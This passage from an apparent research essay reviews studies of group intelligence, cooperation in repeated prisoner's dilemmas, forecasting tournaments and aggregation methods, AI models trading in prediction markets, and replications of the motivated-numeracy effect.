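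The pairs' scores on the three tests fitted a single factor, as Woolley's theory predicts. But this factor correlated at 0.65 with the partners' average ability, compared with 0.15 in the 2010 paper. The researchers then estimated what each characteristic predicted with the others held constant. The numbers below are in standard deviations, so 0.33 means a pair one standard deviation above average in ability scored about a third of a standard deviation higher.

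| Characteristic of the pair | What it predicted about the pair's performance |
|---|---|
| Average ability (visual patterns, working alone) | +0.33 |
| Average confidence (on the same test) | +0.32 |
| Average social sensitivity | +0.22 |
| Unequal turn-taking | No reliable effect |
| Two women instead of two men | −0.54 |
| One woman and one man instead of two men | No reliable effect |

Blanchard and colleagues therefore replicated the result for social sensitivity but not the one for equal turn-taking, even though they measured social sensitivity with a different test, in which students identified emotions in composite photographs of faces. The result for women reverses the 2010 finding, and the researchers suspect that their tasks slightly favoured men. Confidence seems to add information that ability doesn't provide. It also strongly predicted how confident the pair would be together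 (0.63), whereas ability didn't predict this once confidence was held constant.

The 0.65 is probably too high as a general estimate. The test of individual ability used the odd-numbered items of the pattern test, and one of the three pair tasks used the even-numbered items. On the other two tasks, students answered each question alone just before answering it together, so the pair's answer started from the two individual ones. Two people who have just met and are solving puzzles also have little to coordinate, whereas a group of five has to decide who does what.

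Blanchard and colleagues also sorted the pairs into types. About 54% were low on ability and confidence, both alone and together, and 14% were high on both. The other 31% had moderate individual ability but did much better together. These pairs shared the talking less equally than the low pairs, which may mean that the partner who knew more took the lead. Letting that partner lead would be sensible on a puzzle, if the partners can tell who knows more.

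### When someone can prove the answer

Psychologists who study groups distinguish problems whose answer one member can demonstrate to the rest from matters of judgment. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, anyone who sees that the ball costs 5 cents can show it in one line of arithmetic. If groups always accept a proof, a group solves such a problem whenever at least one member does. The Sydney study also included a geography test, which the researchers dropped from the factor because it fitted poorly with the other tasks. Students had to say, for example, which of two Australian states has more people, and a student who knew the answer could not prove it to the others.

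The table compares how pairs did with how they would have done if they had answered correctly whenever at least one partner was right. The last column assumes that the partners' errors are unrelated, which makes its figures somewhat too high because both partners tend to get hard questions wrong.

| Test | One person | Pair | Pair, if one correct partner were always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 48% | 70% | 73% |
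| Choosing a DVD player | 58% | 74% | 83% |
| Visual patterns | 69% | 80% | 90% |
| Geography | 71% | 75% | 92% |

Pairs came closest to the limit on the cognitive reflection test and fell furthest short on geography, as the distinction predicts. The pattern was similar in Woolley's first study. The cleverest member's score correlated at 0.33 with the group's results on visual puzzles, where that member could prove a solution, but at about zero with its results on moral reasoning and shopping tasks. Forty groups are too few to be sure of this difference. Blanchard and colleagues also cite a review in which a single group factor appeared for tasks with a clear right answer but not for open-ended ones. They suggest that Woolley's battery mostly measured teamwork because so many of its tasks were open-ended.

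How much a group gains from better members therefore depends on the task. Suppose three people work independently, and one solves 90% of problems while the other two solve 30% each. If only one of them has to solve a problem, the team solves 95%. Training the weaker two until they solve 50% raises the average member's accuracy by 13 points but the team's by only 2.4. If every member must instead get a separate part right, as when three people each write one section of a contract, the same training raises the team's success from 8% to 23%. Training the strongest member would help more than training the weaker two in the first case, but would help very little in the second.

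### If the members themselves improved

None of these studies made anybody more able, so they can't show by themselves what raising ability would do. Woolley and Blanchard both assigned people to groups at random, which stops clever people from choosing each other as partners but doesn't separate ability from education or practice with puzzles.

Even if ability caused all of the difference, the gains from realistic improvements would be small. An extra year of schooling adds perhaps two IQ points, by Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's estimates. In randomly formed groups of three, average IQ has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. With Woolley's correlation of 0.15, two more points for every member would move a typical group from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. With Blanchard's 0.65, they would move a typical pair to about the 55th. Training in a specific skill could do much more on tasks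 that need it. Forecasting tournaments come closer to testing this, because they have trained people and put top forecasters together in teams.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Puzzles don't show how groups perform when their members' interests conflict. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos studied this in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave students a test of visual patterns and sorted them by score into more and less able groups that were otherwise similar. Members of each group then played games for money against one another in changing pairs.

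One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so each round was followed by three more on average. A player who defects against a cooperative partner therefore gains 2 units in that round, but loses 23 in every later round if the defection ends the cooperation.

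Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the more able groups came to cooperate almost all the time, while the less able groups cooperated less and less often. The more able groups earned more as a result. Two players who always cooperate earn almost twice as much as two who always defect.

The more able players don't seem to have been nicer, since they cooperated no more than the others when another round was less likely. Intelligence made much less difference in games where immediate and long-run gains don't conflict. The less able players also applied their strategies less consistently and more often defected against a partner who had just cooperated.

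Small lapses of this kind can substantially reduce what both players earn. Suppose both players copy whatever the other did last, and one defects by mistake. The other defects in reply while the first goes back to cooperating, and they keep taking turns defecting, earning 31 a round on average instead of 48. A pair gets through four rounds without a slip 66% of the time if each player slips 5% of the time, but only 27% of the time if each slips 15% of the time. A modest difference between individuals therefore becomes a large difference between groups, whereas differences shrink when averaging cancels people's separate errors.

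(Cooperation within a group can be bad for everybody else. Two firms that keep their prices high for years are also cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.)

*Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), a later study by the same three economists, compared groups sorted by ability with mixed groups. Mixed groups cooperated more and earned more on average. Lower scorers did better in mixed groups than in sorted ones, while higher scorers did worse, partly because they played more harshly there. An employer who put all the most able people in one team could therefore create one excellent team and still leave the organization as a whole worse off. Making the less able players more consistent would probably help their partners as well as themselves, but these experiments changed only who played with whom, not anyone's ability.

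## What training, teamwork and pooling add to forecasts

Unlike the studies of working groups, forecasting research has tried to make people better at the task. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Each group could choose its own forecasters and its own way of combining their forecasts. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere, won so decisively that IARPA dropped the other groups after two years.

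In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, the project's members credit five things for its more accurate forecasts: spotting talent, training people, putting them in teams, putting the best of them in elite teams, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. The first four make individuals better and the last makes better use of them, so the project is a good case for studying whether the two kinds of gain add together.

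### What the project did to its forecasters

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. The 2,246 people who started the first year were not typical citizens, since all had a degree, 83% were men, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

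The researchers randomly assigned people to training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for mistakes such as overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of others' forecasts, or to join an online team that could share news and argue. Some others traded in prediction markets. At the end of the first year, the top 2% (60 people) became "superforecasters" and worked in five teams of twelve.

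The table gives average Brier scores for the second year at three stages in the life of a question. Mellers and colleagues use a 0-to-2 version of the score, so these figures are half of theirs, and always forecasting 50% again scores 0.25.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
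| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle two weeks, training cut the error of people working alone by 8%, joining a team cut it by 18%, and the two together cut it by 28%. An 8% gain is small, but remarkable for 45 minutes of instruction whose effects lasted the whole forecasting season. Seeing other people's forecasts without being able to talk to them also helped, but less than joining a team.

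The superforecasters had half the error of untrained people working alone, but they were not randomly assigned. They had already forecast well, they worked with other good forecasters, and they tried much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Luck explains little of their lead, because their accuracy did not regress to the mean in either of two consecutive years (Mellers 2015, *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*). It is harder to say how much came from talent, effort and working with one another. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy among 743 of the participants, but it compared people who already differed.

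### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster's Brier score can fall for several reasons, some of which matter more to a crowd than others. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) splits a forecaster's performance into three parts. Bias is systematic error in one direction, information is variation in the forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is variation that doesn't.

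They explain this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about the tosses should say 25% every time. One who sees the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Those forecasts average 25%, so there is no bias. Their variance and their covariance with the outcome are both 0.0625, so all of the variation is information.

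A forecaster who sees the first toss and an unrelated toss, and mistakes the unrelated one for the second, would say 100% when both show heads and 0% otherwise. The average forecast is still 25%, but the variance is now 0.1875. The covariance with the outcome is 0.0625, as before, so information is 0.0625 and the remaining 0.125 is noise. A forecaster who saw no tosses and wrongly thought the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 36% every time, a bias of 0.11.

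In this game the expected Brier score is

variance of the outcome + bias² + noise − information

The outcome's variance is 0.1875, so the noisy forecaster scores 0.1875 + 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.25. That is worse than the 0.1875 scored by someone who always forecasts the base rate.

What happens to these scores when many people play and we average their forecasts depends on what is wrong with them:

| What each person does | One person's score | Score of a large crowd's average |
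|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing, says 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Sees nothing, thinks the coin favours heads, says 36% | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Sees the first toss | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss and a separate unrelated toss | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Half see the first toss, half see the second | 0.125 | 0.094 |

In the fourth row, half the people forecast 100% and half forecast 0% whenever the first toss is heads, so the crowd's forecast is 50%, the same as if nobody had seen an unrelated toss. A course that taught everyone to ignore unrelated tosses would therefore halve each person's score but leave the crowd's score unchanged.

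Real forecasts need a more general version, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, and this ties bias and noise together. Satopää and colleagues therefore imagine adding up all the evidence that bears on an event, for and against, into one number Z\*, which follows a bell curve with variance 1. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster reads the evidence imperfectly and ends up with a different number, Z. Then

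- bias: μ = E[Z] − E[Z\*]
- information: γ = Cov(Z, Z\*)
- noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*)

and the forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − γ)), where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means knowing everything. The formula assumes that people don't know about their own bias and noise and so can't correct for them, like the forecaster who mistook the unrelated toss for a real one.

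### Which part each change improved

Satopää and colleagues fitted this model to the project's forecasts 30 days before each outcome. The three parts interact, so each one's effect depends on the order in which they change. The researchers averaged the effects over all six orders. The last three columns show how much each part lowered the comparison group's expected Brier score.

| Change | Actual Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
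|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.21 to 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training teams | 0.18 to 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 0.22 to 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 0.19 to 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 0.14 to 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, even though the researchers had designed it to correct biases. In this model, bias means only a tendency to rate change from the status quo as too likely or too unlikely. The researchers rephrased the questions so that "yes" always meant such a change. Only about a fifth of the changes happened. Untrained people expected too many, and training barely lowered that number. The model counts overconfidence as noise, though most people would call it a bias, so some of the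 reduction in noise probably came from people becoming less overconfident. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training also gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean, for example that 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 and 90% only 9 to 1.

Working in teams reduced bias and noise and added information. Team members could share news, which adds information, and the researchers had warned them about groupthink and told them to question one another. The superforecasters had the least bias and noise and the most information, but their lower noise made the biggest difference for them too. This is partly a result of selection, because people with noisy forecasts rarely get into the top 2%. In the last days before a question closed, however, superforecasters pushed their forecasts too close to zero, perhaps because they were competing for first place and thought small gains on many safe questions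 were worth a rare large loss.

All of this depends on the model, and anything systematic that it misses could show up as noise. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data and on an experiment in which they deliberately added bias, noise or information, and it recovered what they had put in.

### How much survives pooling

If training and averaging both work mostly by removing noise, training should help a crowd much less than it helps the crowd's members. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a companion study by the same researchers, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applied the model to several aggregation rules. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people improved the Brier score by 0.05 over a typical individual's. Less noise improved the score by 0.07, while more bias and less information worsened it by 0.02. The net gain was more than twice what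 training did for individuals, and averaging requires only arithmetic. Going from five untrained people to 75 added only a little more.

The companion study also tested a slightly different average, which converts each probability to a position on the bell curve, called a probit (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 98% becomes about 2), averages the probits, and converts the result back to a probability. This method removed noise but left bias and information almost exactly as they were among individuals.

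We can therefore roughly answer the main question by taking the 2021 paper's estimates of each group's bias and information, removing the noise, and recalculating the expected Brier scores. Averaging removes all the noise only if each person's noise is unrelated to everyone else's, which is an optimistic assumption. If a fifth of everyone's noise is shared by the whole group, the calculation comes close to the 0.07 that the companion study found for untrained people, so the last column is probably more realistic. The gains are reductions in the Brier score compared with untrained people who work alone.

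| Group | Gain for one person | Gain for the pooled forecast, if no noise is shared | Gain for the pooled forecast, if a fifth is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, alone | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Trained, in teams | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Superforecasters | 0.115 | 0.046 | 0.068 |

Pooling keeps the groups in the same order but shrinks the gaps between them. Between a tenth and two fifths of the gain from training remains, and between two fifths and two thirds of the gain from teams and from using superforecasters. The model overstates every group's error somewhat (it gives superforecasters about 0.13, but they scored 0.08), so the proportions are more reliable than the scores. Team members may also share more of their noise than strangers do, since they talk to each other, which would make the teams' pooled gain smaller than the last column shows.

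I don't read this as a case against training, since it still brings a gain, though a smaller one. But anyone with a fixed budget who already averages several forecasts should probably spend it on finding informed people and letting them talk to each other. Anyone who relies on one forecaster at a time should train that forecaster.

Better forecasters can also fail together. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes happen in four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. This was one question out of 199, and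 lowering the estimate was still the right policy, but averaging would not have helped people who had all reasoned well from the same facts.

### Why pooled forecasts move away from 50%

The project's best algorithm averaged people's forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and to better forecasters, and then made the result more extreme, so that 70% might become 78%. Forecasters call this last step extremizing, and though it looks reckless, there are good reasons for it.

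Noise in individual forecasts pulls the average of their probabilities towards 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 90%, and noise moves one person's forecast up and another's down by the same distance on the bell curve. The first person says 99% and the second says 61%, because a probability can fall much further below 90% than it can rise above it. Their average is 80%. Averaging probits, the forecasts' positions on the bell curve, gives 90% and so avoids this bias.

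The other reason is that people may know different things. Suppose two forecasters both start at even odds that a ceasefire will hold, and each hears from a different, independent source that moves them to 70%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the two together give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. Averaging their forecasts, as probabilities or as probits, still gives 70%. Averaging loses even more in the coin game. When half the crowd has seen the first toss land heads and half has seen the second land heads, everyone says 50%, so the average is 50%, although between them they know that both tosses were heads.

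If both forecasters had heard the same source, 70% would have been right and 84% overconfident. How far to push the combined forecast toward 0% or 100% therefore depends on how much of their information people share. Satopää and colleagues tested a rule that estimates this from how much the forecasts disagree. For untrained people who worked alone, it did better than any average. For crowds made up almost entirely of teammates, it did worse than averaging probits, because teammates had already shared what they knew and the rule treated some of their noise as private knowledge.

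Past results, where available, can show how far to move the average forecast away from 50%. The companion study's method converts the average probit P into the probability Φ(a + bP), with a and b chosen to fit earlier questions. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, an average of 70% becomes the 78% mentioned above. This correction alone did at least as well as more complicated rules that also weighted people by their record or the age of their forecasts, apart from a slight loss of information. It also reduced bias, because untrained people gave unlikely changes too high a probability, and moving their forecasts away from 50% usually moved them closer to the truth.

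Prediction markets can do some of this without a formula. People trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a probability of 60%. Anyone who knows something the price doesn't reflect can profit by trading on it. In the project's second year, markets beat every rule that didn't use past results, mostly because they were better at bringing out scattered information.

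For superforecasters, plain averaging did about as well as other aggregation rules, except shortly before a question closed. Their remaining disagreements were apparently mostly noise. Better individual forecasters thus make the choice of aggregation rule less important, and a good rule partly compensates for weaker forecasters.

### Markets of AI traders

The project's markets used human traders, and nobody can make people several times more able. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, varied ability much more by using AI models as traders. In each of his first 1,772 markets, three models traded a contract that paid 1 or 0. Each model had only part of the information that determined the payout, but together they always had all of it. Eight teams consisted of three copies of one model, and four mixed different models. He measured ability with a published index that combines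 many standard AI tests, and the teams scored from 7 to 46.

Traders faced four kinds of puzzle. In the easiest, each trader knew the answer to one of three yes-or-no questions, and the contract paid if at least two answers were yes. In the hardest, each trader knew the other two traders' answers but not its own, and the contract paid if exactly two were yes. All three answers were yes, so the right price was 0, but each trader saw two yeses and could at first only put the chance of a payout at 50%.

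The third trader can solve it by thinking about why the other two left the price at 50%. The first trader's choice showed that the second and third answers were not both no. If the third answer were no, the second trader would have seen one yes and one no, concluded that exactly two answers were yes, and raised the price to 1. The second trader did not, so the third answer must also be yes, and the contract is worthless.

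Economic theory predicts that perfectly rational traders would find the right price in all four puzzles. The typical market gave the correct outcome a probability close to 1 in the two easiest puzzles, about 0.73 in the next, and 0.5 in the hardest, which is no better than chance. Letting the models post public comments or trade for more rounds made no clear difference.

More able teams did better on average, but the whole gain came from the worst markets, where weak models had pushed the price to the wrong extreme. Galanis scored each market by its log error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct outcome, which is 0.1 for a price of 90%, 0.7 for 50%, and up to 34.5 for a market that is certain and wrong. The strongest team's average log error was 8.6 lower than the weakest team's, but the median market showed no detectable difference. Log error is extremely large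 for markets that are confident and wrong, so it makes the benefit of ability look larger than a Brier score would.

In April 2026 Galanis ran 576 more markets with three models that were then among the strongest, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows where the markets ended up in the easiest and hardest puzzles. (The remaining markets finished somewhere in between.)

| Puzzle and models | Close to the right price | Confidently wrong | Close to 50% |
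|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest, first wave | 69% | 6% | |
| Easiest, April models | 81% | 0% | |
| Hardest, first wave | 19% | 30% | 38% |
| Hardest, April models | 17% | 10% | 66% |

On the hardest puzzle, the stronger models were no more likely to find the answer but much more likely to stay near 50%. This helps anyone acting on the price, because a confident mistake has about four times the error of a 50% price, as measured by the Brier score. Training similarly made the human forecasters less overconfident without teaching them anything new about the world. Newer models may well solve this puzzle, and results from three traders working on a logic problem may not carry over to a crowd forecasting a civil war.

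These markets also show why individuals might overinvest in their own ability. A trader's profit rose with its own score on the index and fell nearly as much with the average score in its market. Much of what a trader gains by improving comes at the expense of the others, and price accuracy improves less than the trader's profits would suggest.

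## Reasoning skill and political disagreement

Forecasters and traders do best by being right, but on political questions people may also want the answer to suit their side. Dan Kahan argues that skilled reasoners are better at reaching the answer they want, so the most able members of opposing parties end up furthest apart. If he is right, a course that improves everyone's reasoning could widen the divisions in a town.

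### The gun control experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this idea on 1,111 American adults. Each person read about an invented study and had to work out what a table of its results showed. In one version, a city government was considering a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and researchers had compared cities with and without such a ban.

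| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column. Most people given such a table compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and conclude that the ban makes crime worse. The first comparison ignores the cities without a ban, where crime rose even more often. The second ignores that more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not. The right comparison is 75% with 84%, which supports the ban.

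Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the problem. Two versions presented the numbers as evidence about the ban, and two presented them as the results of a skin cream trial. Within each pair, the column headings were swapped, so the same numbers counted either for or against the ban, or meant that the cream either cured rashes or made them worse. Everyone also took a nine-question numeracy test.

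Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, and more numerate people did much better. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% got it right. When the problem was about guns, only 57% of that group did.

People solved the gun problem more often when the right answer suited their side. That advantage was 25 percentage points among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly and 45 among people who had answered seven correctly. To show where the extra 20 points came from, the next table gives the researchers' estimates of how much more often people with seven correct answers solved the gun problem than people with three.

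| | Right answer suits their side | Right answer goes against their side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative Republicans | +21 points | +3 points |
| Liberal Democrats | +32 points | +11 points |

Kahan and colleagues explain this with what they call motivated numeracy, the idea that people check an answer more carefully when they dislike it. A quick reading of the table above suggests, wrongly, that the ban increases crime. A numerate conservative likes that answer and stops there. A numerate liberal dislikes it, works out the percentages and finds the mistake. A less numerate liberal may dislike it just as much but can't find the mistake.

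They conclude that teaching more science or critical thinking won't end such disputes, though they think it valuable for other reasons. In their view, the only remedy is to keep factual questions from becoming signs of political loyalty. Most factual questions never become partisan in this way. For example, Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work against bacteria, and on such questions better reasoners reach better answers.

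The 20-point widening of the gap has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could be quite small. Numeracy did not reduce accuracy in any of the four cells, and across them the more numerate were correct about 17 points more often. The gap widened because numeracy helped people more when they liked the answer, not because skilled people talked themselves into mistakes.

### Trying to repeat the result

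Other researchers soon had trouble finding the effect. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured answers that suited their politics, but did not find a stronger tendency among more numerate people. Kahan objected in an email published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He argued that the new study had a different number of participants and a different spread of numeracy and ideology, so it could not show that the original effect was absent. A guest post for Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) also questioned whether the study was a convincing replication.

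The complaint about sample size is reasonable. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a study with a quarter as many participants as Kahan's would have had a margin of about 32 points on the widening and could easily have missed a true effect of 20 points. But the complaint also applies to the original study. Even an exact repeat, with another 1,111 people, would miss a true effect of 20 points about three times in ten.

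Larger studies followed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, used a problem about immigration policy and radicalization. They also summarize a successful replication by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves and another by Nurse and Grant in Australia. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) preregistered their analysis plan for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*. Yu and Opfer (2024) also preregistered theirs for *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, but after collecting part of their data.

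| Study | Participants | Political topic | Was the gap wider among the more numerate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Gun control | Yes |
| Nurse and Grant | 504 | Climate change | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun control | Not in general |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun control | No |

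Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran the best test so far, in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel built to represent the whole population, and checked beforehand with one of the original researchers that the panel was representative enough. They used Kahan's numbers but gave each person one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

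People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics (P < 0.001), which indicates political bias. But numeracy helped about equally whether the answer suited them (coefficient 0.111) or not (0.110). The interaction, which measures how much more numeracy helps when the answer is welcome, was 0.002 (P = 0.94). This estimate and its P value imply a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the true interaction is unlikely to be larger than about 0.06. If numeracy stopped helping when the answer was unwelcome, as Kahan's account suggests, the interaction would be at least 0.11.

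The results on individual topics don't give the theory much support either. On gun control, the less numerate half of the participants were 19 points more accurate when the correct answer suited their politics, while the more numerate half were only 2 points more accurate. This reverses the original pattern, but could be due to chance (P = 0.089). Only taxation leaned towards Kahan's prediction, which could also be chance (P = 0.069).

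Researchers count the earlier studies differently. In 2020 Connor and colleagues listed four sets of successful replications, including the one by Kahan and Peters, whereas in 2023 Stagnaro and colleagues listed one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. But small samples can't explain why a study with a better sample, twice the size of the original, didn't find the effect. On present evidence, numerate people are about as biased as everyone else on problems like this, though they are right more often. A course on regression to the mean would therefore probably help the speed-camera committee even after the cameras had become a party issue, but members would still read the evidence more accurately when it supported their side.

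### Making the evidence easier to read

The bias seems to shrink when the evidence is easier to understand. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, asked people whether a table showed that allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns raised or lowered support for extremism. They then gave everyone the same table again with help. In one experiment they explained how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In another they printed the percentages next to the raw numbers, which reduced it a lot.

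Yu and Opfer drew the numbers as bars on two lines of equal length, so that people could compare the shares by eye. Accuracy rose from 43% with an ordinary table to 56% with the lines. The gain was about the same for skin cream as for gun control, so the lines didn't make people noticeably less partisan. Giving people a better display is much quicker than making them numerate. People who can't work out an answer may fall back on what they already believe, which would explain why making the shares easier to compare helps.

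### Prior beliefs instead of party loyalty

Party affiliation usually correlates with prior belief, which makes experiments like Kahan's hard to interpret. Swapping the column headings turns a result that Democrats welcome, and that most of them expect, into one that is unwelcome and surprising. Looking harder at surprising results is sensible even when nothing political is at stake. Someone whose bathroom scales show a gain of ten kilos overnight will weigh themselves again, but won't bother if the scales show their usual weight.

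Someone who has read a lot of evidence that gun bans reduce crime may suspect a mistake in a table that seems to show the opposite, and a numerate person is more likely to find it. This could produce Kahan's pattern even in people with no party loyalty. Stagnaro and colleagues credit this rival explanation to *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020). On this view, good reasoners rely more on their prior beliefs, and party is only a rough guide to those beliefs.

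One of Kahan's own results fits this. Whatever their politics, people did much better on the gun problem when the correct answer was that the ban increased crime. For a person of average numeracy and average politics, the difference was about 26 points. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that many participants of all parties expected a ban not to work.

To separate bias from sensible use of prior beliefs, researchers need to know what an unbiased person would conclude. The same three researchers worked this out in *Bayesian or biased* (2020). In their first study, 501 Americans rated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. One statement was that average wages rose during Barack Obama's last four years as president. Half of the statements favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. After each rating, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which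 they knew was right two times in three. Later they rated all the statements again.

By Bayes' rule, a signal of TRUE doubles the odds that a statement is true. Someone who began at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, should therefore move to 3 to 1, or 75%. If the statement favoured Democrats, a Democrat who went from 60% to 85% would have moved too far, and a Republican who went from 60% to 65% would not have moved far enough. Across two studies, people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test ended up closer to the correct figure, and there was little sign that they leaned further towards their own party than other people did.

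The design also avoids relying on what people say about evidence, which can be a poor guide to how much they learn from it. When the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed women research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease, the heavy coffee drinkers criticized the research more than the others did but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. However, a signal of TRUE or FALSE gives people little to argue against, so this experiment might miss a bias that appears when they can look for flaws in a long report.

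The evidence for the rival account is also mixed. Yu and Opfer asked people beforehand what effect they expected the gun ban or the skin cream to have. More numerate people did better than less numerate people only when the data matched their expectations, and this was as true of skin cream as of guns, as one would expect if prior beliefs were responsible. But Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and their participants were right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their beliefs, but taking this into account reduced the effect of party only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Numeracy changed neither effect. It seems that party loyalty and prior beliefs both bias how people read data, and that skill neither increases nor reduces either bias.

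### Judging political news

Reading a table is an unusual task, and two recent studies used news instead. In *Mind over bias* (Borghi, Tappin and colleagues, 2026), 504 people in the UK rated nearly 5,000 news messages between them. Participants favoured messages that suited their views, on political and non-political topics alike. Cognitive reflection made little difference to this bias, and on political topics it was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more. Results for the ability to hold back a first response were inconclusive.

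In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) gave a news quiz to broadly representative samples in Austria, Germany and the UK. The quiz covered immigration, climate change, inequality, and science and public health, including some conspiracy theories. People with more education or higher scores on a visual pattern test did better, including on stories where the right answer contradicted their views. As in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues, the overall bias toward answers that fit people's views did not vary with ability.

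On the science topic, by contrast, more education didn't make people better at telling true stories from false ones, and it made them more likely to answer according to their existing opinions. In a second round, participants saw a fairly reliable report on each answer and could change their minds. On science, people with higher test scores were more inclined to discount reports that contradicted them.

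A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how ability can work in both directions. Suppose a person thinks a story is equally likely to be true or false, and then forms an impression of it that is right with probability q. Being right is worth 1 if the truth is welcome and 1 − v if it isn't, so v measures how strongly the person prefers one answer. Someone who would like the story to be true, but whose impression is that it is false, expects to gain q(1 − v) by calling it false and 1 − q by calling it true. They will call it false only if

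q > 1 / (2 − v)

With v = 0.5, the threshold is 67%. A person whose impressions are right 70% of the time accepts the unwelcome answer and a person at 60% does not, so ability reduces the effect of bias. But if abler people also care more, a person whose impressions are right 75% of the time might have v = 0.7. Their threshold would then be 77%, so they would reject the unwelcome answer and call the story true, even though they are a better judge than the person at 70%.

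Cefala and colleagues found that, for the science stories, people with higher ability held stronger opinions. Their claim is more limited than Kahan's. Skill itself helps people accept unwelcome facts, but on a few topics the most skilled people also have the strongest views. Training that improved skill without strengthening opinions should still help, although the study didn't train anyone. People who trusted institutions more showed less bias.

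### Why educated partisans disagree most

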